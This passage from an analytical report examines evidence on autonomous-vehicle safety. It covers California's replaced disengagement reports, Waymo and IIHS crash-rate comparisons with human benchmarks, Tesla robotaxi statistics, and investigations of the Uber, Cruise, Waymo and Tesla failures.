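Both assumptions are realistic. Robohub notes that city streets with pedestrians are much harder than highways, and that safety drivers typically take over if they have any doubt, though each company handles doubt differently. The Robot Report, writing about the 2023 reports, said that each company decides what counts as a disengagement. Replaying each takeover in a simulator, as Google said it did, can help separate necessary takeovers from unnecessary ones, but the count then depends on the simulator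 and on how the company chooses to use the result.

### The rules that replaced disengagement reports

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that dropped the disengagement reports. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It also describes the old duty as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, although the regulation limited the definition to deactivations involving failures or safety. This discrepancy makes it unsurprising that companies' counts were inconsistent.

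The main replacement is a report of system failures. It covers cases where a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists the reports each type of permit requires.

| Permit | Collisions and miles | System failures | Hard braking | Immobilized vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
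| Testing with a safety driver | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Driverless testing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deployment | Yes | Mainly Level 3 | No | Yes |

Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue notices when autonomous vehicles break traffic laws, and companies must pass these notices on to the DMV. The first monthly reports were due in late August and the first quarterly reports at the end of September.

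For questions about new conditions, the exchange has advantages and drawbacks. Deployed fleets now have to report more, including every time a driverless car gets stuck, which is likely when a cautious planner meets a scene it can't handle. PDM-Closed's wait behind a wreck would have counted as getting stuck. Hard braking also has the advantage of not depending on how readily a safety driver takes over. The version the DMV proposed in February counted braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, with a loss of at least 3 m/s, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. That limit leaves out many city streets, and the count includes braking that was the right response.

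The definition of a system failure is more worrying. PlanT 2.0 failed at the construction site without cones even though none of its components malfunctioned. If a safety driver on a public road prevented the same mistake, a company could argue that there was no malfunction or degradation to report. The old rule was vague, but it did cover takeovers needed for safety. Unless the DMV reads "malfunction" broadly, the new report may omit many failures caused by distribution shift.

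Level 2 systems are still not on this list. However, the new rules let the DMV consider a manufacturer's demonstrations and media sources when it decides whether a vehicle counts as autonomous, so a company's own label may not be decisive.

### What records of conditions could show

A 2024 California bill proposed collecting much of the missing detail. The text on LegiScan lists the exact location of each disengagement, the weather, the road surface, the traffic, any construction or emergency, and who initiated the disengagement. These details would be far more useful alongside the miles driven in each condition, because a count of takeovers in the rain, for example, means little without the distance driven in the rain.

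With both, anyone could compute a generalization gap for each company. Let *D* be the number of disengagements and *M* the miles driven, in new and in familiar conditions. The ratio

(*D*_new / *M*_new) / (*D*_familiar / *M*_familiar)

shows how much more often the system needs help when conditions change. A company's general caution largely cancels out. If its drivers take over four times as often as necessary in both conditions, the factor of four appears above and below the line. It doesn't cancel if drivers become more nervous in the rain, which they probably do, and a company that avoids the worst weather will look more robust than it is.

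Small counts would limit what the ratio can show. Suppose a company has one disengagement per 25,000 miles in ordinary driving and four in 50,000 miles through construction zones. The rate is twice as high in construction zones, but even if the true rates were equal, chance would produce four or more disengagements there about one time in seven. With five times as many construction miles and the same doubling, chance would produce such a result about one time in 300. Zoox had 20 disengagements in the whole year, so splitting them by weather, place and type of obstacle would leave a handful in each group. "New" would also need a definition that an outsider can check, such as a fleet's first 100,000 miles in a city.

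Even better records wouldn't isolate the effect of explicit world structure, because the companies differ in many other ways. The most informative comparison would follow one fleet through a change of architecture. Tesla made such a change in 2024, when it replaced its hand-written planner while many of the same cars kept driving the same roads with the same cameras. The training data also changed, so this comparison wouldn't fully isolate the architecture either, but it would hold far more constant than comparing Waymo with Tesla. California's reports contain no record of how the change affected the cars because they were at Level 2.

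## Crash rates of deployed fleets

Crash records cover much of the driverless traffic that California's disengagement reports left out. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles nationwide. Waymo combines its reports with its mileage and finds that, through June 2026, its vehicles had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million driverless miles. This is strong evidence that a hybrid system can drive safely on city streets that its developers have mapped in advance. The evidence is much weaker for distribution shift, because almost no published crash rate separates familiar conditions from new ones.

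### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo counts a crash as an injury crash if it hurt anyone, inside or outside the Waymo car, whoever was at fault. It had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. The benchmark method comes from peer-reviewed work by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo. In outline, it is

*b* = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …) / (1 − *u*),

where *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rates at which human drivers have police-reported injury crashes in each part of a city, *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the shares of Waymo's miles in those parts, and *u* is the share of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. The rates cover passenger vehicles in the places where Waymo operates and leave out freeways. The weights matter because dense districts have more crashes per mile, and Waymo drives there more than the average resident does.

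NHTSA estimates *u* at 32 percent, which raises the benchmark by almost half. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to about 74 percent. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag deployed, so they serve as a check. Waymo's rate for these crashes was 0.29 per million miles, also 82 percent below the benchmark of 1.61.

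| City | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does, so the differences between cities in the last column come more from the human drivers than from Waymo.

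The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it represents average driving rather than careful driving. The age of the cars explains little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than cars overall and 90 percent fewer than cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

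### An independent count by the insurance institute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, reached a similar result with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation switched off, incidents that weren't really crashes, and two without a usable description, which left 736.

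The researchers read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, or 22 percent. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower than that of human drivers.

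Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that 89 Waymo, Cruise and other crashes are too few to set against 24 million human ones. (The 89 are in fact Waymo's alone, including those with a safety driver.) But a small sample on one side doesn't make a comparison meaningless. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of two crash rates is roughly

ratio · exp(±1.96 · √(1/*a* + 1/*b*)),

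where *a* and *b* are the two numbers of crashes. With 64 Waymo crashes and about 900,000 human ones, the second fraction is practically zero and the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.40. A hundred times as many human crashes would not change it. Jalopnik also complains that Waymo's cars stayed off highways, but Teoh and colleagues removed interstates and freeways from the human figures too.

Jalopnik's complaint about data cleaning is stronger. Driverless Waymo cars had 372 of the 736 incidents, and if all of them counted, Waymo's rate would be 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. The result depends on the researchers' judgement that 308 of the 372 were too minor to count. For Waymo to match the human rate, they would have to be wrong about 139 of those 308, or 45 percent, which seems unlikely. The federal records mention police involvement in only 16 percent of the incidents the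 researchers coded as not reportable, and counting that share of Waymo's excluded incidents would still leave its rate 44 percent below the human rate.

Empty cars also make Waymo's injury figures look better. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, and 81 percent of the crashes with empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent of those with passengers. If the empty cars had been as likely to be in an injury crash as the occupied ones, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would fall from 81 to roughly 74 percent, which is still large.

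### Why Austin and San Francisco looked worse

In Austin, Waymo had 3.60 crashes per million miles, slightly above the human rate of 3.48. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that the sample was small. Waymo had two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is compatible with any true rate from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. It has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84 percent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark, so the early result was probably due to chance.

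In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 35 percent fewer crashes than human drivers, while Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. Part of the difference comes from the kind of crash counted, since in Teoh and colleagues' data Waymo's injury crash rate is 76 percent below that of human drivers. The human benchmarks also differ by a factor of about five, with Teoh and colleagues using 1.27 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo using 6.71. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest presumably comes from location, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive. In Los Angeles, the two benchmarks differ by little more than the adjustment for unreported crashes.

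The ranking of cities depends on which figures are used. Archer (2026) reports in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* that the gap in crash rates between robotaxis and human drivers is widest in Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues' figures also show the widest gap there, but in Waymo's figures for injury crashes the gap is widest in San Francisco, and Phoenix ranks fourth of five cities.

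### What a record of zero crashes can establish

Small fleets often report that they have had no crashes at all. Suppose crashes happen independently at a true rate of *r* per mile. The chance of none in *n* miles is then e^(−*rn*). This chance is 5 percent when *rn* is about 3, so a fleet with no crashes in *n* miles can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above

3 / *n*.

*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla made this claim on its July earnings call. With zero incidents in 380,000 miles, the 95 percent upper confidence limit is 7.9 incidents per million miles, about twice the human crash rate that Teoh and colleagues found. Drivers who crashed at that human rate would have a 21 percent chance of driving the same distance without a crash. Live in the Future's *Tesla's Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With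 Zero Incidents* uses a different benchmark and puts the chance at 35 percent. It calculates that Tesla would need nearly three times as many miles without an incident for the result to be statistically significant.

The rule also requires an agreed definition of an event. Federal records list about three driverless Tesla crashes a month from May to July 2026, so Tesla evidently did not consider the earlier ones "notable".

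Fatal crashes are so rare that, until recently, even Waymo's mileage was small for measuring them. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about one over the 50 million miles Waymo had driven. A fleet with the same rate would have a one in three chance of driving that far without a fatal crash. Ruling out the human rate would take about 136 million miles without one. Waymo says it still lacks the mileage to compare fatal crashes separately, so it reports them together with serious injuries. Its figures imply about three crashes in that combined category, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate.

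### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began removing safety monitors from its robotaxis in January 2026. With monitors on board, the fleet had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000 miles (Fortune, 2026). *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reports 24 crashes involving the driverless cars in nearly two million miles through September. Motorhead is a newsletter critical of Tesla, but the crash counts come from federal records.

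| Fleet | What counts as a crash | Crashes | Million miles | Rate per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless, 2021–2024 | One that a person would report to police | 64 | 50 | 1.3 | 1.0–1.6 |
| Waymo, driverless, Austin only | One that a person would report to police | 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 | 0.4–13 |
| Tesla robotaxis with monitors | Any crash in the federal records | 14 | 0.8 | 18 | 10–29 |
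| Tesla robotaxis, driverless | Any crash in the federal records | 24 | 2 | 12 | 8–18 |

Tesla's crash rates include minor bumps, so they are not comparable with the human rate of 4.06. If 22 percent of the 24 driverless crashes were serious enough to report to the police, the same share as in the IIHS sample, Tesla's rate would be about 2.6. The true share is probably higher, because NHTSA raised the damage threshold for federal reports in June 2025. Tesla's rate of police-reportable crashes could be anywhere from 2.6 to 12, a range that includes the human rate.

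Waymo's unfiltered rate of 7.4 is a slightly fairer comparison, and it suggests that Tesla's driverless cars crash more often. Waymo's figure comes from years when companies had to report even trivial contact, which should have made it higher, but it leaves out incidents on private property, which Tesla's may include. Tesla's fleet is also much younger.

Tesla's mileage is also uncertain. In September, Electrek reported a total of one million unsupervised miles, 620,000 of them added to the earlier 380,000. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of nearly two million by the end of that month. If Tesla had driven half as many miles, the driverless crash rate would be twice as high.

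The crash rates don't establish that the cars became safer when the monitors left, because the intervals overlap, Fortune's mileage is extrapolated from paid trips, and the cars were by then driving on other streets with newer software. Smart Cities Dive lists Austin, Miami, Orlando and Tampa as the cities with driverless service in July.

Crash counts without mileage are even harder to interpret. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reports eight crashes in the first two months of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four of these happened in driverless service at about 8 km/h or less, and both injury crashes happened in high-speed testing with a driver on board. The total therefore combines driverless service and high-speed testing, which carry very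 different risks.

### Tesla's supervised driver assistance

Tesla's FSD (Supervised), a Level 2 system sold to car owners, needs a separate assessment because its crash rate measures the driver and the software together. If alert drivers prevent nine out of ten crashes that the software would otherwise cause, the software alone would cause such crashes at ten times the published rate.

Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD (Supervised), compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, an eightfold difference. Electrek notes that Tesla counts its own crashes differently from the national data. The advantage is smaller in comparison with other Teslas. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard on FSD (Supervised), reports that major collisions are 40 to 69 percent less frequent than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on road type,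 which is a factor of 1.7 to 3.2. Even this comparison can't isolate the software's effect, because drivers decide when to switch it on and may prefer to drive themselves when the road looks difficult.

According to Motorhead's figures, Teslas using driver assistance had 414 crashes with airbag deployment off the highway and 536 on it from January to September 2026. City streets thus had 44 percent of the crashes, and Tesla's October safety report puts them at 42 percent of FSD miles. These shares suggest that the software crashes about equally often per mile in both settings, which would be surprising, since city driving is harder. The comparison is rough, however, because the crash counts probably include crashes with Autopilot, Tesla's older system, while the mileage covers only FSD. If people use Autopilot mostly on highways, this mismatch inflates the highway crash rate and makes city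 driving look safer by comparison than it is.

### Differences between fleets other than architecture

Besides their architectures, the fleets differ in several ways that affect their crash rates.

| | Waymo, driverless | Tesla robotaxis | Tesla FSD (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar, radar | Cameras | Cameras |
| Maps | Detailed | No high-definition map | No high-definition map |
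| Operational design domain | Mapped city streets, with freeways left out of the comparison | Service areas in a few cities | Wherever the owner switches it on |
| Human help | Remote staff give information | Monitors at first, remote drivers if needed | A driver at all times |
| Public mileage | By city | Occasional totals | Totals by type of road |

Remote help can hide the events that matter for distribution shift. Waymo's remote staff supply information when a car meets an unusual situation, but the car keeps driving itself. Tesla's remote operators can also steer. Motorhead found five robotaxi crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them after the monitors left. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. The network presumably couldn't handle the scene, but a human was driving when the car crashed, and Tesla still reported its system as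 engaged. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox contain no such case. Neither company publishes how often its cars request help. That rate would provide far more information about unfamiliar scenes than the crashes do.

Reporting rules changed in June 2025, as Waymo (2025) records in its release notes, so total crash counts from before and after the change are not comparable. The change affects counts of injury and airbag crashes much less, since companies must report those in any case. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that federal reports and police records also grade injuries on different scales. No national rule requires companies to report mileage, and Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage data for researchers to calculate a crash rate. IIHS has asked NHTSA to require standardized mileage reports.

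Redactions limit what outsiders can learn about the causes of crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the crash descriptions had some text blacked out, and a few were blacked out entirely. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same problem for fatal crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance. If a company withholds the description, outsiders can't judge whether the scene was unusual.

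### The same fleet in a new city, in the dark and on freeways

Comparing a single fleet's crash rates under different conditions avoids most of these problems, because the sensors and reporting rules stay nearly the same and no human benchmark is needed.

The best data come from new cities. Teoh and colleagues break down Waymo's crashes by city and year. In the years when Waymo drove less than a million driverless miles in a city, it had three crashes in 1.55 million miles, or 1.9 per million. In all other years, it had 1.26 per million. If the true rate were the same in both groups, three or more crashes would occur in the early miles about 31 percent of the time. The data show no clear increase in the crash rate in new cities, but they also can't rule out a rate four times that of the other years.

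Atlanta gives a sharper test. Waymo (2026) added it to the analysis only in June, with seven injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, or 0.81 per million. The other four cities together had 0.67 per million. With only seven crashes, Atlanta's true rate could be anywhere from half to two and a half times that of the other cities, but this range rules out a catastrophic loss like the 2017 pipeline's in CARLA's second town. Waymo's system, as the company launches it, evidently does carry over to new cities.

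Waymo maps a city before it offers rides there, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have criticized the restriction to mapped urban roads. Waymo also decides when the system is ready to operate without safety drivers. The crash rates count only driverless miles, so they don't reflect any weakness that Waymo found and corrected while safety drivers were on board. Waymo's software changes over time, so newer cities get newer software, and the rates pool all versions.

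The total crash rate is also insensitive to changes in how often the system itself makes mistakes. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes, or 0.2 per million miles. If moving to a new city doubled that rate, the total would rise from 1.28 to about 1.48 crashes per million miles, which would add fewer than two crashes over Atlanta's 8.6 million miles. A serious generalization gap could therefore go undetected in such data for years if the failures were rare to begin with.

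Published crash data for darkness and rain don't include the miles driven in those conditions. About 41 percent of Waymo's 64 crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent for human drivers. If Waymo did 41 percent of its driving in the dark, its cars crashed equally often per mile by day and by night, but if it did only 25 percent, they crashed about twice as often in the dark. Only two of the 64 crashes happened on wet roads, too few to estimate a rate even if the mileage were public. Waymo could use its own logs to compare its crash rates in darkness and daylight. It says the lack of detailed human mileage prevents finer benchmarks, but this comparison doesn't require human data.

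Waymo has not published a comparison for freeways because its mileage there is still limited, and none of its current cities gets much snow. Tesla has tested FSD (Supervised) in a new environment, driving more than 793,000 miles in eight European countries with engineers supervising and no collisions that Tesla attributes to the software. By the rule of three for zero events, this excludes only collision rates above 3.8 per million miles, which is about 20 times the rate of major collisions that Tesla reports for FSD (Supervised) elsewhere.

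Even complete records from one fleet could show only how much its crash rate rises under distribution shift, not whether its scene representation limits or causes the increase. Comparing the increases for two fleets with different architectures would cancel out differences in general caution, as with disengagements, but not the effects of lidar and detailed maps, which help more in some conditions than in others. A company could remove these effects by running two architectures in otherwise identical cars on the same streets.

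## Investigations of individual failures

Investigations of single crashes sometimes identify which step inside a driving system failed, which a crash rate cannot show. The two most detailed accounts here, of an Uber crash in 2018 and a Cruise crash in 2023, both trace the failure to an explicit scene description that did not match what was happening on the road. Neither company drove enough afterwards to show whether its repair worked. Waymo kept driving, and its cars continued to pass stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it.

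### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's recorded data and a playback of its sensor readings from Uber. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses these records to reconstruct the last ten seconds before the crash.

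The car ran a modular pipeline with lidar, radar and cameras. Its software put each detected object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class and from the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. Three rules turned out to matter:

- When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history.
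- An object in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The software could still predict a crossing from the person's speed, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
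|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane and standing still, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
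| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in time for the car to stop. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (20 metres per second). Uber capped its deceleration at 7 m/s² and its jerk (how fast deceleration changes) at 5 m/s³. Under those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. Radar had detected her three and a half seconds before that point, but the system did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until almost a second too late.

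Even once the system correctly predicted the collision, it did not respond in time. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking because it worried about false alarms, and this added another delay. By the end of the pause, the car could no longer avoid the collision, and in that case it was designed only to sound a warning and slow down gently. It hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. If it had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as it detected the danger, with the faster build-up of braking that Uber later allowed, it would have hit her at roughly 23 mph.

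Uber's test operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training included such encounters. The situation was out of distribution only for the prediction rules, because the engineers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among pedestrians' possible goals. The car also logged no sensor or system fault during the trip, since every component was working as designed. A company might therefore not have to report such a failure under California's new rule.

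The NTSB named the operator, who had been looking at her phone, as the probable cause rather than the software, and listed Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing factor. It argued that a system under development will have such limitations, so safety depends on the backups. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking.

Uber's new software kept an object's tracking history when its class changed, could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road at any point, and no longer paused before emergency braking. Uber also switched Volvo's braking system back on and put a second person in each car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres and the car braked in time.

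Keeping the tracking history is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it helps with any object whose class is uncertain. The new pedestrian goal covers one case that the engineers now knew about. PDM-Closed forecasts by extending each road user's current motion, whatever its class. With steady tracking, it would presumably have predicted earlier that the woman would enter the car's lane.

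Uber ran the simulation itself, and the simulation repeated a single known scene. When the NTSB published its findings, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, and in 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving division. The lack of a second such crash is therefore very weak evidence that the repair worked.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. According to Smart Cities Dive, the Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it pulled over. She survived with serious injuries.

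Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports that the car accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the first collision. According to Carrier Management (2024), the car afterwards failed to detect where she was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position.

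The software classified the event as a side collision, so it pulled the car over. That is sensible after most minor crashes, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. Here, the right action depended on the fact that a person was under the car, which the scene description no longer included. The main risk of a bottleneck is that the planner will apply a reasonable rule to a wrong description. This can happen even when the object is not unusual, since the car had recognized the pedestrian moments earlier.

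Outsiders know less about this failure than about the one in Tempe. Exponent wrote a second-by-second account, but Stanford CIS (2024) notes that the published version is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The broad sequence of events is clear, but it is much harder to find out which threshold or measurement produced the wrong collision type.

Cruise's handling of the crash also shows that clear logs do not ensure that regulators learn what happened. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise's own statement, part of the DMV's reason was that the company had not disclosed, at a meeting on the morning after the crash, that the car had dragged the pedestrian. A judge at California's utilities commission later directed Cruise to submit a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators.

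In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would remain stopped after a similar collision. Its chief executive resigned, and Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff. General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in late 2024. As with Uber, a plausible repair followed a fairly clear diagnosis, but the fleet stopped operating before anyone could observe whether the repair worked.

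### Waymo's towed pickup, school buses and closed lanes

In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, at an angle across two lanes. A Waymo car hit the pickup, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit it too. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup's orientation did not match the tow truck's. The pickup's motion was unusual because vehicles nearly always move in the direction they face.

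The object was familiar and the cars evidently detected it, so the failure was in prediction, as in Tempe. Every car in the fleet ran the same software, so after the first collision the next car to meet the pickup was likely to make the same mistake, and the second car did. Human drivers don't pose this risk in the same way. Waymo updated its cars within about a month and formally recalled the old software in February 2024. No similar crash seems to have become public since.

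US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past such buses, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo updated its software in November, but the Austin school district recorded more violations afterwards. In December, Waymo filed a recall covering about 3,000 vehicles. Further violations followed in early 2026, and the NTSB began its own investigation.

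The first repair failed even though the rule is simple, the vehicle is large and easy to recognize, and everyone agreed on what the cars had done wrong. Waymo has published much less about which internal step failed than it did for the pickup, so an outsider can't tell whether the cars missed the signals or detected them and drove on. These two faults would need different repairs.

In the most recent case, the California DMV added a freeway ban to Waymo's permit on 11 November 2026. Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes repeated entries into active work zones, with incidents on Route 101 and Interstate 280. A widely shared video also shows a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. The DMV called the cars "an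 imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). According to Fortune, Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted.

Waymo then stopped all its US freeway rides, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Potter notes that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems on highways had led Waymo to halt freeway rides in California. Later in November, Waymo issued two safety recalls on one day, and one of them still had no fix at the end of the month (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

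No public document identifies which internal step caused these incidents. One possible explanation is that the software represented every object correctly but missed what the arrangement meant. A car can drive around a single cone, but a row of cones closes the space behind it. A patrol car weaving slowly across the lanes looks like a slow vehicle with free space beside it, but it is weaving to keep traffic out of that space. A planner that receives objects, lanes and free space may still need a category for "closed", or training that teaches it the equivalent.

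Whatever the cause, these cases limit how much we can expect from Waymo's design. Its separate layer for checking planned paths did not prevent cars from passing stopped buses or entering closed lanes, possibly because that layer relies on the same scene description as the planner.

### Tesla in glare and dust

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes involving Tesla's FSD in poor visibility. In March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal.

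The conditions were ordinary ones, such as glare and airborne dust. Tesla had begun removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, and had added software to detect poor camera visibility, one kind of distribution shift, and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software either did not detect the problem or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

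That last finding bears on legibility, because investigators could learn what FSD had and hadn't detected. A system therefore doesn't need a bottleneck to leave some record of its perception. But the crashes are a poor test of end-to-end driving, because the fatal one happened in November 2023, before Tesla replaced its hand-written planner, and in all nine the lack of radar may matter more than how the software represents the scene.

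The effect of Tesla's update to the detector is hard to assess. Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began to develop the update the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA upgraded the case in 2026, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA was concerned that the updated detector had the same weakness as the original, and it planned to analyse six more recent incidents.

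NHTSA also lacks a reliable count of such crashes. Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying them all uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

The most recent published step seems to be NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, more than twenty months into the investigation. NHTSA asks Tesla for logs, video and drawings of the planned path in each crash, and for the distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. It also asks for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and for Tesla's definition of "regressions", a term Tesla often uses to measure performance. Electrek (2026) gives 12 August as the deadline for Tesla's answers.

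### Tesla at red lights and in turn lanes

A second federal case concerns traffic law. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In the most common types of incident, a car entered an intersection against a red light or moved into a lane of oncoming traffic. By December 2025, the agency had 80 reports.

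At least some of the cars seem to have stopped fully at a red light and then driven on. The network might have misread the light as green, responded to a light meant for another lane, or started for a reason unrelated to the light, such as movement in the next lane. All three would look the same to an outside observer.

To tell such explanations apart, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla has to state how the system classified each signal, sign and lane marking, whether the classification was accurate and whether it conflicted with the map. It also has to state what the car planned to do and give the "failure mechanism".

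These questions follow the stages of a modular pipeline, and Uber's engineers could have answered them from the data that passed between modules. Tesla can report the output of its traffic-light detector, but Elluswamy describes such outputs as auxiliary. If the detector reported a red light and the car drove on, the record would show that the car's action conflicted with the detector's output, but not why. If the detector reported green, its error might not explain the failure, because the driving decision may not have depended on that output.

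Several of the incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there, but does not describe how. A fix for one intersection may not work at others with similar layouts, so it is weak evidence that Tesla had found a general cause.

An older problem also seems to have come back. In February 2023, Tesla recalled an earlier version of the software because, among other faults, it could go straight from a turn-only lane (NHTSA, 2024). The 2025 case includes 11 reports of cars that did this or turned from a lane marked for going straight. Tesla had presumably moved the cars to its end-to-end network between the recall and most of these reports. If so, any rule that engineers wrote in 2023 to fix this may have disappeared with the old planner. The original repair may also never have fully worked, and NHTSA's public documents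 don't show whether either explanation is correct.

Tesla asked for several extensions. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) grants the latest, with the last material due on 17 April 2026. The agency accepted a written narrative for incidents whose agreed data are unavailable, so it will have little to check Tesla's account of the cause against in those cases.

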